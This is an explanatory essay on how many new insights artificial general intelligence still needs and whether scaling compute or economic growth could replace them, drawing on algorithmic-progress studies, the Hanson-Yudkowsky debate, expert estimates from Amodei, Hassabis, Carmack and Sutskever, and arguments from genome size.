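# How many new insights AGI needs, and whether growth could replace them

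## What the question means by AGI, insight and growth

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a skilled human can. Some people who follow the field closely think it is already here, and others think it is decades away. Much of this disagreement comes from different views on how many fundamental ideas researchers still have to find.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks that known methods more or less suffice. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held a hypothesis he had written up in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". In that interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026), he named a few ingredients that matter most, including computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and a training objective that keeps working as systems grow.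 John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AGI startup Keen Technologies, thinks more new ideas are needed. Soon after leaving Meta at the end of 2022, he said in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* that the field felt "a half-dozen more insights away" from AGI.

Others think a rich enough world would reach AGI however many new insights it needs. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so a civilisation with enough cheap computing could in principle repeat that search. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* presents forecasts in which falling computing costs and rising AI budgets make even a computation of that size affordable fairly soon.

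The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* has entries on whether current techniques will scale to AGI and on how many insights are still needed. It warns that some of the disputes it lists may be confusions over definitions, and that warning is apt for the dispute over the number of missing insights.

### Why the count depends on the definition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI only if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They score models on ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The most serious gap was in storing long-term memories.

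In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a forecasting contest's definition of AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They point out that this is a much higher bar than AI that outperforms humans at great expense, or cheap AI with uneven abilities.

Suppose a laboratory fixes memory with one new idea, and the resulting system passes all ten parts of the test but costs $5,000 an hour to run. The system is AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, so only one insight was missing. It is not yet AGI by the contest's definition, because someone still has to make it cheaper. That might take a second idea, or it might only take cheaper chips, which need no new idea about AI. A stricter definition therefore always adds work, but it adds insights only where money and hardware are not enough. A test score also doesn't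 show how many insights are missing, because the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked might take four ideas, one idea, or just a larger model.

The definition at the head of this section is close to the one in Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson's AGI could "readily" perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could do so within a year. He allows for many narrow AIs working together, which may lower the number of insights needed because nobody has to discover how to combine every ability in one system. Carmack meant a being that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, roughly on a level with humans, and not necessarily of great economic importance, so his estimate of half a dozen insights is not directly comparable with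 Amodei's estimate of near zero.

The same thing happened in public in the autumn of 2026. In September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally believed that his company had reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term had become marketing. Seven weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (2026), in *From "Three to Five Years" to "Two to Three Years"*. Brockman's reading implies that nothing is missing, while Hassabis's implies that AGI still needs new ideas, more computing power or both.

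As of December 2026, AI systems can do much of what any of these definitions requires. In ten days of November, they helped produce a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and several other mathematical results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, draft a tax return from a wage statement, and format a contract while booking a tennis court. But people still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, and AI systems are weaker at messy real-world work. In July, Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, reviewed experiments that put AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they had to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He listed the gap between clean and messy tasks as one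 of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

### Insight, compute, algorithmic progress and scaling

An insight is a new idea about how to build AI that gives more ability from the same resources. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu recalls the economist Paul Romer's point that ideas, unlike most goods, do not become scarce with use. Any number of people can apply the chain rule from calculus, whereas people who share a building each get less room. So the world needs to find a missing insight only once, and a single laboratory can do that for everyone if the idea gets out.

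"Breakthrough" is best kept for a large insight. It is hard to tell where one insight ends and the next begins. People also disagree about lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, whether the training takes a day or a month. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.

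Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, much as a car needs less fuel for the same journey when its engine improves. Insights and many small adjustments both contribute to it.

Davidson combines compute and algorithmic progress in one quantity, "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 equals one of 10^26 FLOP with 2020 software. A developer still using the 2020 software could match it by buying ten times the hardware.

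Scaling means improving AI by adding compute and data to known methods, whereas an insight is the discovery of a better method. For example, a student who works through twice as many practice papers using the same study method is scaling. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) similarly lists the scaling of models and data and "technological paradigm shifts" as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence.

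In practice, insight and growth depend on each other. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that past paradigms mattered because they let scaling continue after an older method had stopped turning extra resources into results. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on a replacement for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, while those models still improve with scale. Skeptics of these models disagree about how much of the current approach needs to change. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else.

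The underlying question is whether more compute can always substitute for new ideas. Davidson's framework assumes that it can. Each insight is then equivalent to some amount of extra FLOP, and a "missing" insight would only reduce the compute that AGI requires. If known methods instead lack something that no amount of compute can make up for, AGI has to wait for the insight that supplies it. Two people can agree on what today's AI does badly and still disagree about whether more compute would be enough to fix it.

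### Serial and parallel work

Even if researchers agreed on how many insights are missing, they would not know how long it would take to find them. Suppose six are missing and each takes one team two years to find. If the insights are independent, six teams working in parallel can find them all in two years. If they are serial, each can be found only after the previous one has made the next problem visible or testable. Finding all six then takes twelve years, unless the other five teams can shorten each step by joining the team already working on it.

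Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the six ideas form two separate chains of three, the wait is six years. The longest chain sets the minimum wait, so six missing ideas could take anywhere from two to twelve years.

The recent history of AI looks at least partly serial. In his list of landmarks, Alexander dates the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering to 2024. Researchers could hardly have trained a model to reason at length in words before they had one that could write coherent paragraphs.

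### Two claims about economic growth

People who say that growth will bring AGI may mean either of two things, and the claims need different evidence.

One claim is that growth speeds up the discovery of insights, because a larger and richer world employs more researchers. AGI would still need the same number of insights, but they would come sooner. Alexander makes a version of this argument. He says that fields gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant even as the easy discoveries run out. AI might strengthen the effect. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a loop in which more ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas. At full strength, though, the loop needs AI that substitutes very effectively for human labour,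 in research as well as production. Such AI is already close to AGI, so the full loop cannot explain how the world gets there. Only a weaker loop could help, in which AI takes over some research tasks before it can take over all of them. Davidson's model includes such a loop.

The other claim is that growth makes new insights unnecessary, because a sufficiently rich world could buy enough computing to reach AGI with what it already knows. It could scale existing methods much further. Davidson assumes that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to reach AGI with the ideas of 2020. He adds that experts would have needed two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run, and those experiments would surely have produced some small new ideas. A more extreme option is brute force, a known search that takes an enormous amount of computing, such as rerunning evolution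 in simulation.

A combination lock shows the difference. Someone who has forgotten a ten-digit code can ask friends to help work it out, and more friends may mean a quicker answer, which is the claim about insights. Or they can try all ten billion codes, which would take about 950 years at three seconds a try. A machine that tries a thousand codes a second would need less than four months, and nobody would need a new idea about the code. But brute force works only if the searcher knows how to list the candidates and the lock opens when the right one comes up. A search for AGI would also need a list of candidates and a way to recognise success, and either of these might take an insight.

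The two claims are easy to confuse because a growing economy usually supplies more researchers and more chips at once, and AI researchers need chips for their experiments. If a world hired ever more researchers but never built another chip, only the claim about insights would predict faster progress. The claim about computing, unlike the other, would predict AGI even in a world that stopped all research but went on building chips. A record of past discoveries is evidence mainly about the first case.

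Both claims depend on how fast growth is. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. Under super-exponential growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. According to Open Philanthropy, world output now doubles every 20 to 30 years. Open Philanthropy calls growth "explosive" when it reaches 30% a year, which is a doubling every two to three years. In the table, both kinds of growth start with a doubling time of 24 years, and each super-exponential doubling takes half as long as the one before.

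| Size of the economy (today = 1) | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, super-exponential | Yearly growth during that doubling, super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 48 | 36 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 72 | 42 | 12% |
| 16 | 96 | 45 | 26% |
| 32 | 120 | 46.5 | 59% |

The two economies would look the same for the first 24 years. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which is 240 years in the exponential economy and just under 48 in the one whose doublings get shorter. No real economy could keep to the faster schedule for long, because it would have to reach infinite size in year 48. But a few shortened doublings would be enough to make a purchase that looked centuries away affordable within a single working life.

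## What counts as one insight, and how much past ones contributed

Anyone who says AGI still needs six insights must have some idea of what counts as one. The obvious guide is the insights that brought AI this far, but people who list those also disagree on how many there were.

### Two lists of the same history

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay of May 2026 lists just six landmarks. The first three are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with extra layers between input and output) in 1967, and modern deep learning in 2010. The three more recent ones are the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and models that reason before they answer.

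In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, compiled a much longer list and built a forecasting model on it. The group tried to include every insight that the AI of the time required. The list goes back to Han dynasty China, according to *More Insight Timelines*. Chinese mathematicians of that period already solved simultaneous equations by the elimination method that schools teach today. That method is part of linear algebra, which neural networks use.

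Both lists can be fair because they serve different purposes. Alexander wanted to know how far back AGI would have to branch off from language models, much as a biologist looks for the last common ancestor of two species. He needed only the points where a skeptic might say the field took a wrong turn. Nobody expects AGI to do without linear algebra, so he had no reason to include it. The Median Group wanted a complete list of ideas, so it had to include linear algebra.

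Alexander's entries are also broad. "Modern deep learning" covers backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each connection in a network should change, which researchers had used since the 1980s. It also covers the move to graphics chips and several tricks for training deeper networks. He has no entry between 1967 and 2010, which leaves out the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. LSTMs are a side branch on Alexander's tree, although they were a leading design for language models until the transformer replaced them.

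Suppose two people agree that the field already has three-quarters of the ideas it needs. If one counts six past insights and the other counts 150, the first will say two are missing and the second will say fifty. Their answers differ by a factor of 25 even though they hold the same view. Two people can also disagree while giving the same answer, if both say "two" but one means two advances as large as the transformer and the other means two small adjustments.

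### Was the transformer one insight?

It isn't obvious that the transformer was a single insight, though people often use it as the unit to avoid having to define what counts as one. They ask how many more breakthroughs "the size of the transformer" AGI needs.

The transformer's central mechanism is self-attention, which lets a model weigh every other word in a passage directly as it processes each one. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, made self-attention famous, but several papers had already used it in 2016, and a simpler form of attention had helped translation systems since 2014. The transformer also borrowed shortcut connections between layers, which came from image recognition, and a method for keeping the numbers inside a network in a sensible range.

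Earlier language systems combined attention with recurrence, in which a network such as an LSTM reads word by word and can't start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. The main contribution of Vaswani and colleagues, in 2017, was to show that a translation system works well with attention and no recurrence. This lets a chip process all the words of a passage at once during training.

The number of insights that separated the field from the transformer depends on the year you count from. In 2016, nearly all the parts had been published, so a researcher who said the field was one insight away would have been right. In 2013, the right answer would have been closer to five. Saying that AGI needs "one more transformer" could therefore mean that it needs a single clever combination of published ideas, or a chain of discoveries that has hardly begun.

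### Measuring ideas by the compute they save

Researchers can measure how much each idea contributed instead of counting ideas, usually by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with half the compute, its gain is 2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated such gains from the historical record. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of a known formula for the prediction error L:

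L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if new ideas made every model a little larger and every text collection a little longer. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

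Over the nine years to 2023, that rate compounds to about a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Anson Ho has since become more doubtful, conceding in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the 2024 study wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

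Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer and estimated its gain at a factor of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of all the progress in the period on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. But they warn that their method cannot reliably measure the effect of a specific innovation. The method is also little help in judging whether progress came in large jumps, because its formula assumes the same percentage improvement every year.

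Measuring how much a single idea contributed takes experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced one part of a small transformer at a time, such as the component that tracks word order or the procedure that adjusts the network during training, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

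The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small scale, but the combined changes made it only 7.9 times as efficient. How much an idea contributes therefore depends on which other ideas are already in place, so multiplying the separate gains from a list of insights doesn't reliably give their total effect.

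In a second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A transformer without four later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one. The LSTM improved more slowly, so it fell further behind as compute increased.

They calculated that one other change, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, also becomes more valuable with scale. The old rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, put too much of the compute into model size. In 2022 the research behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Following the old rule wastes more compute as the budget grows.

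Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, about 10^22 FLOP. They estimated that the early transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352, the corrected rule by 3.7, and everything else they included by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, and the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the corrected rule, together account for 88%.

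These results make the transformer a very inconsistent unit for counting insights. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives another estimate, comparing the transformer with a translation system from 2014.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Other designs, by statistical fit | 7.2 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 system, same English–French translation score | 61 |
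| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at 2017 budgets | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, at 2023 budgets | 352 |

The largest figure is also the least certain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends a trend from small experiments to budgets about 100,000 times larger. In the Epoch AI review, Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Ho also quotes a total gain of more than 20,000 from extending the same experiments to 10^23 FLOP, which suggests how much the estimate depends on the fit and the budget chosen. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total.

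Even if the figures are right, they explain a gain of only 3,360, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, or nearly a fifth of the total on the same logarithmic scale. Better data might explain the rest, or many small ideas that nobody has tested, or the 22,000 might be too high.

### Better data and unnamed tricks

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a list of famous ideas misses much of what made models more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

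The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people building such collections were drawing on the whole web and training a separate program to predict which documents would improve a model. That program makes a model more capable with the same resources, so it counts as an insight, though a minor one. But the extra web pages are a resource, and so is the time of the experts whom AI companies pay to write training examples. For this reason, Beren objects in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress".

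Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Tests on small models can't measure that benefit. Clean data may also matter less to a large model, which has room to absorb a lot of bad data.

The other study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on a broad knowledge test to its training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Even after adjustment for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Nobody has traced those differences to particular ideas. They may come from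 experimentation, fine-tuning, or models built for a special purpose.

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier. Their regression can't measure what the transformer contributed, because the transformer was already standard when their data begin, and the benefit of a design that makes good use of compute is counted as a benefit of compute. The result is therefore not evidence that ideas hardly matter.

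### A few deep insights or many small ones

The argument about lumpiness predates these measurements. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. One team might find the last insight and leap ahead if intelligence rests on a few deep ones, but if it rests on thousands of small ones, no team is likely to have them all. A book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues collects the exchange.

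Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights", in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI*. By architecture he meant knowledge of how to learn, such as knowing to look for causes. His main example was the Bayes net, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. It lets a program reason about medicine or machinery by the same rules. He asked readers to recall how much more lawful intelligence had come to seem to them, and to extrapolate.

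Hanson was drawn to the opposite lesson, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had taken from his own program, Eurisko. Eurisko searched for useful rules of thumb, and Lenat concluded from it that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. So he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Cyc stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a link between two items, and a separate program chains such facts into proofs. The company behind Cyc says it contains 25 million of these facts.

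Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's post on Cyc with only a list of his earlier essays. One of them imagines engineers who don't understand arithmetic and try to build a calculator by storing sums one at a time. However many they store, some sums will be missing, whereas someone who understands addition needs only a few rules. Hanson answered that Lenat's team would probably agree with all of this. His answer is reasonable, because the parable shows that a rule is better than stored answers where a rule exists, but not that common sense has such a rule.

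Hanson later argued more generally, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most of the value in tools lies in specialised ones and that the same should be true of intelligence. He says that living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, although academics like to reduce their subjects to a simple essence. He adds that even the human advantages in language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in architecture.

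The two sides did agree that people could build machine intelligence by hand from "a few big and lots of little insights", according to a passage from the debate book quoted in Issawiki's *AI safety field consensus*. They disagreed about the proportions of big and little insights.

Today's language models are neither Bayes nets nor collections of hand-written facts, so both of the favourite examples have aged badly. Gundlach and colleagues found that one change of architecture outweighed all the other changes they tested put together, which gives Yudkowsky some support. The data results fit Hanson's view better. Lenat was wrong about typing facts in, but the idea that machines learned slowly because they knew so little fits systems that became capable by training on much of the internet. The transformer is also an awkward example for Yudkowsky's side, because it contains no theory of causes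 or evidence and much of its advantage comes from keeping chips busy.

Measurements of this kind cannot settle the dispute, because all these studies deal mainly with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They largely miss the last two of Alexander's landmarks. Training on human feedback makes a model far more useful without reducing the compute that pretraining needs. For models that reason before answering, Ho's Epoch AI review gives a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

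A harder problem is that an insight no amount of compute could replace would have no finite size on this scale. If Yudkowsky's deep insights exist, some may be of this kind.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The measurements show that an idea's value can depend on how much compute its user has, which blurs the line between ideas and resources. Suppose error falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−p) under an old method and to C^(−q) under a new one, where q is larger. Switching then cuts the compute needed to reach the same error by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(1−p/q), where C is the compute the old method would use. If p is four-fifths of q, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the idea about four times as valuable.

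Something like this seems to have happened with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its gain over the LSTM more than quadrupled from 2017 budgets to 2023 budgets. The increase required bigger budgets but no new insight. Still, the same budgets would have achieved much less with LSTMs, so the idea behind the transformer deserves credit too. There is no correct way to divide the credit between the idea and the budgets, just as there is no way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

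This makes the historical record a poor guide to how often new ideas arrive. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that share one design and differ only in their growing compute. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as a slightly older transformer. Because the design never changes, the yearly gain over the LSTM involves no new insights.

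It also weakens an argument for Hanson's side. In a 2013 survey quoted by Hernandez and Brown, Katja Grace found that algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems improved in small steps, along a fairly smooth curve. For language models, a single large insight and a steadily rising budget could also produce a smooth curve, so such a curve is weaker evidence of many small insights.

Forecasters usually assume that capability tracks effective compute, in which case better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which they help only as long as there is enough physical compute to make use of them. Beyond that point, better algorithms do nothing until someone builds more chips. Real algorithms probably lie somewhere between these two cases.

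Scale also affects discovery, because an idea that helps only large models may look mediocre, or even harmful, in the small experiments that researchers can afford to run often. Ho's Epoch AI review suggests that training on human feedback and training to reason would both have been a waste of time on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Many ideas also look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI.

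Some of the insights that seem to be missing may therefore already be in print. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander expects that if scaling stalls, the laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have. If one of those works, an observer today could fairly say either that AGI is one insight away or that it needs no new insights, only a large enough test of an existing one.

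## Estimates of how many insights are missing

The best-known estimates of how many insights AGI still needs range from none to about half a dozen. The people who give them seldom define "insight", and they have different end points in mind.

### From none to half a dozen

Amodei's estimate is close to zero. In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. By April, in Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*, he thought at most one or two big ideas were missing, with about even odds that none were.

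Taken literally, the April answer means that AGI needs between half an idea and one idea on average. The January answer implies a slightly higher average. The change is small, but his estimate of the time until AGI fell from 5–10 years in January to 2–3 years in October, seemingly for other reasons. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that AI agents had become useful in people's work and that several technologies he had thought further off were coming together. In October he also drew on progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, according to The Paper.

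Whether AGI needs no new insights or one could affect how suddenly AI improves. If nothing is missing, AI should improve fairly gradually as companies add computing power. If one idea is missing, the first system to use it could keep all the abilities in which today's models already beat people, such as recalling facts from almost any field, and might jump well past human ability. The jump isn't certain, since the first version of a new idea often works poorly.

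In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. This is almost the same range as Hassabis gave, but for a goal well beyond AGI. The transformer can count as one insight or about five, depending on the starting year, so Yudkowsky's upper figure could mean two insights or about ten.

Carmack based his estimate on past progress. He told Dallas Innovates that the previous decade's advances came from "a handful of relatively simple ideas", and he felt that a half-dozen more would be enough. By that count, the field would already have roughly half the ideas it needs. He knew the literature fairly well by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, had given him a list of about 40 papers that supposedly covered 90% of what mattered, and he had worked through all of them.

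He also thought AI lacked associative memory, goals and plans of its own, and a way to combine the three main kinds of learning (from labelled examples, from raw data, and from trial and error). No program could yet behave like a mouse or a cat. But he was almost certain that the tools of deep learning would lead to AGI, so the missing insights would add to deep learning rather than replace it.

Sutskever now puts more weight on new ideas than he once seemed to. Patel interviewed him while he was still at OpenAI and titled one chapter of the conversation "New ideas are overrated". In November 2025 Sutskever, by then running his own startup, Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025. He did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

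Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He gives the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. We can't infer from this how many insights are missing, because fixing the problem might take one new idea or a dozen.

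Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, thought that deep learning alone would not lead to AGI, according to Brodsky's *Beyond big models*. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the society, wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules. For example, a language model might propose an answer, and a symbolic program could check its logic. Rossi works at IBM, which is developing such hybrids and published Brodsky's article.

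A survey result like this is evidence only against the estimate that no insights are missing, because a researcher who thinks AGI needs one modest addition to deep learning would give the same answer as one who wants to start from scratch.

### Listing gaps instead of ideas

Naming what AI can't do is easier than counting the ideas it needs. In January Hassabis listed four gaps: continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. (A context window is the material a model can take into account at one time.) In April he added a fifth, consistency across different kinds of task. He thinks at most two big ideas are missing, so he must expect either one idea to close several gaps or ordinary engineering to close some of them.

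One idea could plausibly help with memory, learning and planning together. Companies freeze a model after training it, so whatever it picks up during a job stays in its context window and disappears afterwards. Steve Newman, a software engineer, writes in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) that everything current models do, "they do in their first hour on the job". Hassabis agreed with his interviewer in April that the usual remedy, putting everything into the context window, is "duct tape". A window of a million tokens (a token is roughly a word) holds only about 20 minutes of live video, and the model still has to find the relevant part.

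During sleep, the brain replays important episodes and works them into what it already knows. A program that did this well might remember more, learn on the job and keep track of a long plan. DeepMind's Atari-playing program used part of this idea in 2013, when it learned by replaying its own past games.

Newman suspects that continual learning depends on how many examples a model needs. A model that needs thousands can't learn much from a single project. A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, whereas Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by August 2025 and were still working up to motorways and snow. Sutskever's complaint about generalisation is closely related, and if all these gaps have the same cause, one insight might close them all. But Newman also thinks that "sample efficiency", the usual name for learning from few examples, is probably a crude label for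 a mix of different abilities. In that case, closing the five gaps could take far more than five insights.

Enough compute might close other gaps without any new idea. A model that learns by trial and error usually gets its score only at the end of an attempt. Newman estimates that it learns roughly one bit per attempt, which is very little if each attempt is a month-long project. A value function would help by estimating partway through whether the attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows she made a mistake before the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks a model could learn the same things without them, only more slowly. More compute can therefore replace this insight. Sutskever considers poor generalisation a more fundamental problem.

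It is sometimes unclear whether a failure comes from the AI or from how people use it. Hassabis often asks whether a system could invent a game as good as Go from a general description, such as one that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master. In April he said that today's systems clearly can't, and that he thought something was still missing. He then considered that nothing might be missing, and that no sufficiently creative person had yet learned to use the tools well enough.

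Lists of missing insights also leave out any that nobody has noticed yet. Newman remembers the film shows at an annual computer graphics conference in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year the images looked real to him, until the next year's films added shadows, or hair that moved properly, and made the old ones look like cartoons. He thinks AI is a little like that, and admits he doesn't know what current systems lack. If he is right, today's lists are too short, because closing each gap will reveal others.

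### The genome argument

Carmack and Newman both try to get around this problem by looking at DNA, which contains the instructions for building the one thing everyone accepts as a general intelligence. They reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Carmack infers that the program for AGI will be a few tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write, whereas the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines. He bases this on the size of a person's DNA, which totals less than a gigabyte. He puts the brain's share at about 40 megabytes and adds that it is "not tightly coded".

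Newman also starts from DNA, but he thinks of each bit as a decision. The genome holds a few billion bits, most of which evolution has optimised. After excluding the bits for the rest of the body and some junk DNA, he estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions. He doubts that any language model's design contains nearly as many, so he considers current AI very crude.

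Carmack and Newman use practically the same number. At eight bits per byte, Carmack's 40 megabytes are 320 million bits, which fits Newman's "hundreds of millions". They disagree only about whether that is a small amount of code or a large amount of tuning.

Carmack's conclusion doesn't follow from the 40 megabytes alone. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes would be a million lines of code, and 30,000 lines is only 3% of that. He is therefore assuming that about 97% of the brain's DNA is repetition or has nothing to do with intelligence. That may be true, since much of that DNA must deal with growing and feeding cells, but we can't tell from the size of the genome.

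He also assumes that DNA specifies everything needed to produce a working brain. But a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and a brain needs years of experience before it can do much. Software also depends on things outside its core code. Carmack himself notes that the core code of GPT-3, an early large language model, is only thousands of lines long but relies on a large framework of other software. GPT-3 also needed an enormous amount of text.

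Even if the program is short, it may be very hard to find. A file of 125 bytes, about three lines of code, can take 2^1000 different forms, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. So a program's length is weak evidence of how many ideas someone needs to write it.

Newman's inference has a different weakness, because a tuned decision doesn't have to come from an insight. Evolution tuned the brain without any insight, and computers can also adjust settings automatically. Some of evolution's tuning solved problems that AI doesn't have, such as how to grow a brain from a single cell or run it on very little energy. Still, his comparison is fair in an important respect, because it compares the design of the brain with the design of a language model and leaves out what either learns later. A child learns from a tiny fraction of the data that a model needs, so some of the brain's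 extra tuning probably matters.

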